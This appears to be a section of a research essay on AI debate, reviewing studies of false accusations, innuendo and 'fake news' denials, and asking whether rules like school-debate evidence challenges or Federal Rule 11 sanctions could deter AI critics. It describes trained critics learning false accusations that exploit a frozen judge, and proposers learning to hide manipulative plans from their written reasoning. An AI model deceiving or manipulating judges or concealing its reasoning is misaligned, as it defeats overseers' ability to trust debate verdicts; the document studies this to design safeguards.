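Accusing someone of unethical conduct can also make the accuser look principled. Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, had 592 people read a presenter's ideas for rescuing a company whose glue contained a chemical that might cause cancer. About half of them also read a second presenter's proposals, some of which were ethically questionable. Trust in the first presenter averaged 5.65 on a seven-point scale when that presenter called these proposals unethical, and 5.26 when the presenter said nothing about them.

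A similar effect occurred in an in-person laboratory session with 99 students, where an actor exaggerated everyone's test scores to get the group more money. When a second actor called this unethical, students entrusted that actor with an average of $1.51 in a later investment game, compared with $1.19 without the accusation. They reported trusting the first actor less, but did not give him significantly less money.

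In most of these experiments, the accusations were true and the participants could see that they were. The main exception was a study of 568 people, some of whom read that a presenter had called a rival's solutions unethical before they saw the solutions. They rated the presenter then, and again after seeing whether the accusation was true. For comparison, other participants saw the presenter make a neutral factual remark or say nothing.

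| Presenter's response | Trust before seeing the solutions | Trust if the solutions were unethical | Trust if the solutions were ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | 4.54 | 5.28 | 3.94 |
| Neutral remark | 4.92 | 4.62 | 4.77 |
| Silence | 4.14 | 4.13 | 4.15 |

Kennedy and Schweitzer conclude that being caught in a false accusation did not reduce trust below the level for silence, since the gap between the accuser's 3.94 and the silent presenter's 4.15 could be due to chance. When a footnote adds back 35 people who had failed an attention check, the scores are 3.58 and 4.11, a significant difference. The footnote describes the two analyses as nearly identical, but they cannot both describe the same ratings, because one group's scores are far less spread out in the larger sample than adding people could make them. The study therefore leaves it unclear whether people trust an exposed false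 accuser less than someone who stayed silent.

Under either estimate of the trust lost through exposure, a false accuser could on average end up more trusted than if they had stayed silent. An unchecked accusation raises trust by 0.40 points compared with silence. If exposure lowers trust by 0.21 points, a false accusation still raises trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 66%. If exposure lowers it by 0.53 points, the threshold is 43%. These figures are rough, and a presenter who only wanted to be trusted would have done better with the neutral remark.

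Kennedy and Schweitzer attribute the gain in trust to the risk an accuser takes. Accusers may face retaliation or lose their reputation, so people infer that they care about the principle at stake. An AI critic takes no such risk, and the inference is unreliable even when the accuser is a person. *The pot calling the kettle black* (2012) found in six studies that people who had just recalled their own misconduct judged others more harshly and presented themselves as more ethical.

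An accuser's apparent motives also matter. In another experiment, with 191 students, Kennedy and Schweitzer found that accusers neither gained nor lost trust if they had just made an unethical proposal themselves. A judge who knows that an AI critic is rewarded for winning might likewise doubt that it accuses on principle. But the students who suspected Player B still shifted blame to the other players, so a critic's accusations may work even if the judge doesn't trust it.

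### Questions and attacks on motives

Player B asked a question and named no one, but earlier research had found that suggesting wrongdoing can be enough to do damage. According to Rucker and Pratkanis, a 1981 study of innuendo by Wegner and colleagues found that a negative newspaper headline could seriously harm a political candidate's reputation, regardless of how credible the source was or whether the rumour was true.

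Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) proposed an explanation in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. People expect questioners to have a reason for what they ask, so they treat a leading question as evidence for what it implies. The person answering may add to the damage by trying to cooperate. In the bridge debate, the critic could ask, "Why did my opponent describe the accident before the inspections?" This suggests a motive without claiming one, so the proposer has no statement to refute, and a rule against false accusations might not cover such a question.

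*Study suggests attacking the motives of scientists is just as damaging* (Dolan, 2018) reports on an experiment in which attacks on scientists' motives reduced belief in a scientific claim as much as attacks on the research did. If judges of AI debates respond in the same way, a critic who can find nothing wrong with the case for a new bridge could attack the proposer's motives instead and be just as persuasive. A judge who has the proposer's whole argument may be harder to sway than someone reading about a scientist's claim, but the experiment did not test this.

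### Calling a true report false

Politicians sometimes respond to a true report about their conduct by calling it fake. This is a false accusation at the meta level, because it attacks the report instead of defending the conduct. Legal scholars call the benefit politicians get from this the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about offensive remarks that one of four former politicians, two from each party, had really made. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false and misleading. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while the other blamed political opponents. The other participants saw no response.

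Among participants who had read about the remarks, the version of these claims about uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and the version that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Party loyalty explains only part of the effect, since blaming opponents also raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among supporters of the other party.

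The effect on belief was less consistent. When Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician had said the words, 44% of people who saw no response agreed, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a claim that the story was false. Three earlier experiments used vaguer questions and found no significant change in belief, even though the politician's support generally rose. Some people may have rewarded the politician without believing the denial. A judge could make the same mistake by marking an argument down because of an accusation the judge doesn't believe.

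Attempts to discredit a story did not reduce trust in the media, the original accuser, compared with saying nothing. However, only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with. Each participant also saw only one attempt, so the experiments don't rule out an effect from repeated attempts.

The claims produced no significant gain in support in three of the four tests where participants watched a video of the remarks. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. This pattern fits the evidence from AI judges, who benefited from accusations about programs they could trace. But the wording also differed, because politicians called the videos deepfakes (fabrications made with AI) and the written stories false and misleading. The video result is also four years old, and convincing fakes are now much easier to make, so people may find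 it more plausible that a genuine video is fake.

People can also reject a fake for reasons that have little to do with checking it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a faked recording of General al-Burhan, who leads Sudan's army. Most people distrusted the recording, but mainly because the story posted with it conflicted with their politics. They would presumably have distrusted a genuine recording for the same reason.

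An accusation of fakery may help the accuser even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a legal analysis of international criminal trials, points out that such a claim can delay proceedings and force the other side into expensive disputes between experts. In a debate with a limited number of turns, the honest side would use up a turn on its reply.

### Replies and corrections

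Schiff and colleagues compared three replies to a scandal in an experiment with 2,996 people. Calling the story false gained the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology did. A simple denial fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Every group saw a reply, so the experiment cannot show how much a simple denial helps compared with no reply.

In one experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim that the story was false. The politician gained 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check and almost nothing with it. This suggests that another level of argument can repair the damage, but the gain without the fact-check was barely distinguishable from chance. The correction was also presented as a fact-check, whereas in AI debate it would come from the opponent, who has as much to gain from the judge's verdict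 as the accuser.

Rucker and Pratkanis drew a gloomier conclusion from their remaining experiment, in which 60 students read about two invented countries, Klarvonia and Pangeria, that fought over uranium. On average, students blamed Pangeria more if Klarvonia had accused it of preparing an attack (5.23 on a nine-point scale) than if Klarvonia had said nothing (4.50). Some students also read about rumours in the news media that Klarvonia had attacked first, and they blamed Pangeria less (4.40) than students who did not read this (5.33).

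The news report did not reduce the effect of the accusation, which Rucker and Pratkanis took as a sign of how robust the tactic is. But the report moved blame at least as far in the opposite direction, so students who read both should have blamed Pangeria about as much as students who read neither. Even with the report, Klarvonia did better by accusing than it would have done by staying silent.

The effect of a correction may also fade. Reason's *Hit or Myth* describes experiments by the psychologist Ruth Mayo in which many people gradually forgot the "not" in a denial, so someone who says "I did not harass her" may end up associated with harassment. This matters less in AI debate if the judge rules right after reading the transcript. It could matter more in long debates, or if the same person judges related questions over several weeks.

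Professional judges can resist corrections as well. UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001) recounts the case of Gary Dotson, whose accuser withdrew a rape accusation six years after he went to prison. The original judge refused to overturn the conviction, and DNA evidence cleared Dotson four years later. The judge had to decide whether to believe the retraction, whereas the DNA test did not depend on anyone's word. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a duty to reach the right verdict does not always lead a judge to accept a true correction.

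No innocent person answered a false accusation in any of these experiments. The other players in the video game never replied to Player B, and the rival presenter never defended the ethical solutions. The politicians did reply, but the reports about them were true. The experiments therefore didn't test the case most relevant to AI debate, where a rebuttal is meant to protect an honest proposer from a false charge.

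### From audiences to judges

The participants in these experiments did not have to reach a correct verdict and often could not check the accusation. A judge in AI debate knows that one side may be lying, sees replies, and can check which parts of an accusation the transcript supports. These differences should make false accusations less effective in debate, especially when the judge can verify them.

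Warning the judge may help less than it seems. Rucker and Pratkanis cite a 1984 experiment by Toris and DePaulo, in which interviewers told to expect deception called more people deceptive but were no better at spotting who was lying. A judge who became similarly cynical about critics would lower both *f* and *t* in the accusation model.

A trained critic could also have larger effects than those in these experiments, because the researchers wrote only one or two accusations and did not refine them, whereas training would. Training could strengthen even a modest effect. If judges are evenly split and an accusation shifts their opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, about 8 in every 100 verdicts change. That is close to the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured for manipulation itself.

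Player B accused the others only twice, and the second accusation neither strengthened nor weakened the effect. More repetition could help the judge. A person who judged hundreds of debates would see the critic attack nearly every answer. If that person also learned how many of those answers were correct, they might stop treating an accusation alone as evidence.

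## Institutions that penalise a failed accusation

In those experiments, a false accuser faced nothing worse than distrust. Competitive debating and the American federal courts can penalise an accuser whose charge fails. Both have written rules, and researchers have surveyed the federal judges who apply the courts' rules.

### Charges that stop a debate round

The National Speech & Debate Association is the largest school debating organisation in the United States. Its *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* lets a debater interrupt a round to formally challenge an opponent's evidence, but only for three offences. Distortion means adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, such as deleting "not". Non-existent evidence includes any quotation whose source the accused debater cannot produce. Clipping means claiming to have read a whole passage aloud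 after skipping parts of it.

The accuser must declare a formal charge and name the offence. The judge then stops the round, examines the evidence and rules. The accused loses the round if the judge upholds the charge, and otherwise the accuser loses it. Losing the round is a harsher penalty than the one Krabbe proposed for failed challenges.

The accused still risks more than the accuser. A debater who distorts evidence or uses non-existent evidence is normally disqualified from the whole tournament, while an accuser whose claim fails loses one round.

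The accuser also needs proof. In one of the manual's examples, a team says that its opponents removed the word "not" from a quotation, but the challenge fails because the team has no copy of the original. This would be unfair if debaters could hide their sources, but they have to show them on request, and refusing is an offence. Under the current rules for laptops and phones, officials handling a protest may search a debater's device for relevant files. If the debater refuses, the protest succeeds.

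The manual gives no figures on how often debaters bring formal charges or how often judges uphold them, but its rules have some weaknesses. An accuser stakes only their chance of winning the round, so a debater who is likely to lose anyway risks little by making a doubtful charge, as with objections in the physics debates. The rule also discourages honest debaters who are ahead from reporting real distortions. Someone with a 90% chance of winning does better to keep quiet unless the judge is more than 90% likely to uphold the charge.

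Some charges carry even less risk for the accuser. A team may bring a charge after the round, and the penalty for failing is to lose that round, which is little threat to a team that has already lost it. A coach or another adult from the school has to file the charge, which probably discourages frivolous ones. A team facing a formal charge may also respond with its own. The judge rules on the two separately, in order, and can give both teams a loss. But in the manual's example, a failed countercharge leaves the first ruling in place, so it seems to carry no extra penalty.

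Debaters can also attack evidence informally, without stopping the round or risking anything, and the judge treats this like any other argument. An accusation of misleading framing would have to be made this way. The manual treats it as an offence to attribute to an author a view the author was attacking, but even that charge cannot stop a round.

### How Rule 11 produced satellite litigation

A lawsuit is an accusation, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows courts to punish lawyers and parties who file one without a reasonable basis. The rule also covers defences and other filings. The other side usually invokes it by asking the court for sanctions. That request is a meta-level accusation that the opponent's filing is improper, and it can also be baseless.

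*Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas, 2010) traces the rule's history for the New York City Bar. The original version punished only wilful violations and led to about 25 reported cases in 45 years. From 1983, the rule required a "reasonable inquiry" into the facts and the law before filing. A judge who found a violation now had to impose a sanction, which could include paying the opponent's legal costs.

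The rule's drafters hoped to reduce frivolous claims and speed up litigation. Instead, at least 6,000 reported cases followed in ten years, according to a scholar quoted by Berman and colleagues. Lawyers called these side disputes satellite litigation. By 1985, the legal scholar Georgene Vairo wrote, the rule "had become a tool of abuse in the opinion of most commentators". *Practice & Procedure Under Rule 11* (1986) quotes a judge's ironic remark that a party trying to obstruct and delay a case might welcome the growing number of these disputes.

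The disputes were less common than the criticism suggests. The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991), from the research arm of the federal courts, estimates that they arose in 2% to 3% of cases in five courts. Judges there made 769 rulings on sanctions and imposed them in 205 (27%). They never ruled on many other requests, even after the underlying issue was settled.

Not every failed request for sanctions is a false accusation, but judges thought many were. In a survey of federal trial judges, 95% of those who answered the question said at least some requests were themselves groundless. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11*, the full report on the same research, 38% of judges thought half or more were groundless. Half of the judges said requests usually increased hostility between the lawyers, and 8% said they usually reduced it.

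The incentives help explain this. At least 70% of the sanctions orders in each of the five courts made the offender pay the other side, with median awards between $1,000 and $3,776. A successful request could therefore bring in money, and adding one to another motion cost little. The accused had a reason to keep fighting, because dropping a weak claim might look like admitting a violation. In principle, an accuser who made a groundless request could face sanctions too. The podcast *Civil Procedure* tells law students that this allows "some infinite regress".

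Even so, 81% of the judges thought the rule's overall effect was positive, and 80% wanted to keep it unchanged. The survey did not include lawyers or their clients, who had to pay for the disputes.

### Twenty-one days to withdraw

A 1993 revision of the rule requires a party that wants sanctions to write a separate motion describing the specific misconduct, send it to the opponent, and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. Under this provision, which lawyers call the safe harbor, the accuser cannot file the motion if the opponent withdraws or corrects the disputed claim in that time.

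The drafters also reduced the reward for accusing. Judges no longer have to impose a sanction when they find a violation, and a fine normally goes to the court instead of the accuser. The court may award the costs of the motion to whichever side wins it, so a failed accuser may have to pay the opponent's costs. The draft that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1991 also allowed this.

For *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (2005), Rauma and Willging asked 127 judges who had worked under the old rule how the safe harbor had affected the number of Rule 11 disputes. About 45% said it had reduced them and 5% said it had increased them. The rest saw no change or couldn't say. The judges were recalling events from more than ten years earlier, and because the drafters changed several things at once, the drop may be due as much to the smaller reward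 as to the waiting period.

The gentler rule does not seem to have encouraged baseless lawsuits. In the 2005 survey, 7% of judges thought groundless litigation had become a larger problem, while 19% thought it had become a smaller one. The current version of the rule was preferred by 87%, and the 1983 version by 5%.

After the revision, parties could also argue about whether the accuser had followed the procedure. In *R.B. Ventures v. Shane*, a case that Berman and colleagues describe, a New York court refused sanctions because the accuser had not given the opponent the chance to withdraw. This adds another level to the dispute, but it is easy to settle, because checking whether 21 days passed doesn't require a judge to decide whether anyone's claim was reasonable.

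Judges may also begin sanctions proceedings themselves, and then the safe harbor does not apply. The Second Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, held that a judge who gives a lawyer no chance to withdraw a document can impose sanctions only for actual bad faith, not for unreasonable conduct alone. The trial judge had accepted that the law firm acted in good faith, so the appeals court cancelled the sanction.

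### Whether honest accusers stay silent

Critics of the 1983 rule worried most about its effect on civil rights lawyers, who often bring claims that are hard to prove or that ask a court to extend the law. In four of the five courts the Federal Judicial Center studied, Rule 11 disputes were at least about twice as common in civil rights cases as in contract cases. But judges were less likely to punish civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers. Depending on the court, they imposed sanctions in 7% to 26% of rulings on these plaintiffs and their lawyers, compared with 22% to 33% of all other rulings.

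One of the researchers read the files of every civil rights case that led to sanctions in these courts. He concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. Only 5% of judges in the survey thought that Rule 11 had held back the law's development.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because court files don't record the lawsuits that lawyers were afraid to bring, and judges rarely hear about them. The files also cover only five courts, and judges elsewhere sometimes punished people who were right. Appeals courts overturned sanctions in 69 published decisions from 1984 to 1989. In about 13 of these, one reason was that the trial judge had punished a good claim or defence.

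Lawyers' views on Rule 11 depended on which side they usually represented. Shapard, Cort and colleagues surveyed judges and lawyers in 1995, after the rule had become milder, and published the results in *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Among lawyers who mostly represented plaintiffs, 27% wanted to change the rule further to avoid deterring valid filings, even if more groundless ones got through. 12% of defendants' lawyers and 7% of judges agreed. Among judges, 32% wanted a tougher rule even if it deterred some valid filings.

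### What carries over to AI debate

The table separates the two kinds of accusation under Rule 11, since a lawsuit and a request for sanctions carry different risks.

| | Formal charge in school debating | Lawsuit | Request for sanctions since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if it fails | Losing the round | A sanction, if the claim had no reasonable basis | The cost of the motion, possibly the opponent's costs too, and a sanction if it was groundless |
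| Evidence needed to begin | The original source | A reasonable inquiry into facts and law | A description of the specific misconduct |
| Who rules | The round's judge, with some appeals to officials | The trial judge, with appeals to a higher court | The trial judge, with appeals to a higher court |
| Honest accusers deterred | Probably those who are already winning | Probably some, but nobody knows how many | Unclear |

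The debating rules suggest giving AI critics two ways to accuse. To make a formal charge, a critic would have to quote the disputed passage, and a program could check that the quotation appears in the proposer's solution. A critic that invented a quotation would lose immediately. This rule would have stopped one trick that worked on the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiments, and it would hardly deter honest critics, who can copy a quotation exactly.

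Losing the debate may be too small a penalty, though. A critic whose expected share of the judge's votes is 10% loses only 0.1 of reward by forfeiting. To deter a critic that is already losing, the rules have to give a failed formal charge a lower reward than an ordinary defeat.

Accusations of manipulation would mostly remain informal, as they do in school debating. The critic in the bridge debate can quote the passage about the accident, but no source document shows why the proposer put it first. The nearest equivalent to searching a laptop would be to let the judge read the proposer's private reasoning. That might expose a plan to frighten the judge, but a proposer that lost debates for writing such plans down would probably learn not to write them.

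Rule 11 suggests a problem with the penalties that Wells and colleagues proposed for spurious critiques. A proposer that gained reward from successful complaints might complain about every critique. A developer could take reward from the critic without giving it to the proposer, much as the 1993 revision of Rule 11 sends most fines to the court. The proposer would still benefit from discrediting a critique, because doing so would help it win the original dispute.

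A safe harbor is harder to copy. If a critic could withdraw a challenged accusation without penalty, it could make a false accusation in every debate and gain whenever the proposer failed to respond. Withdrawal would need a small penalty, lower than the one for persisting and losing. A lawyer already faces something like this, since writing a motion takes time and a reputation for empty threats is bad for business.

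In both institutions, as in AI debate, whoever rules on the accusation usually also decides the main dispute, but AI debate normally has no appeal. Human judges would also apply a penalty less consistently than a frozen AI judge. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of the rulings that the Federal Judicial Center examined and another in 57%. However, a critic could learn exactly which false accusations go unpenalised by a frozen judge.

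About 51% of judges rated prompt rulings on whether a case should go ahead as very effective at controlling groundless litigation, compared with 23% for Rule 11 sanctions, which punish it. The equivalent in AI debate is for the judge to settle the original question whenever possible, as the judge in the logarithm debate did by checking the algebra. But the judge can't do this in the debates where accusations of manipulation would matter most.

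The comparison is weakest on how penalties deter. Several judges wrote that Rule 11 was more useful as a threat than in practice, and about two thirds had warned lawyers that a filing might lead to sanctions. A warning can be enough for lawyers because sanctions can include a public reprimand or referral to a disciplinary body, and lawyers have careers to protect, which a critic in training does not. The DeepMind runs suggest that a written rule against false accusations would probably achieve little unless breaking it reduced the critic's reward often enough for training to change its behaviour.
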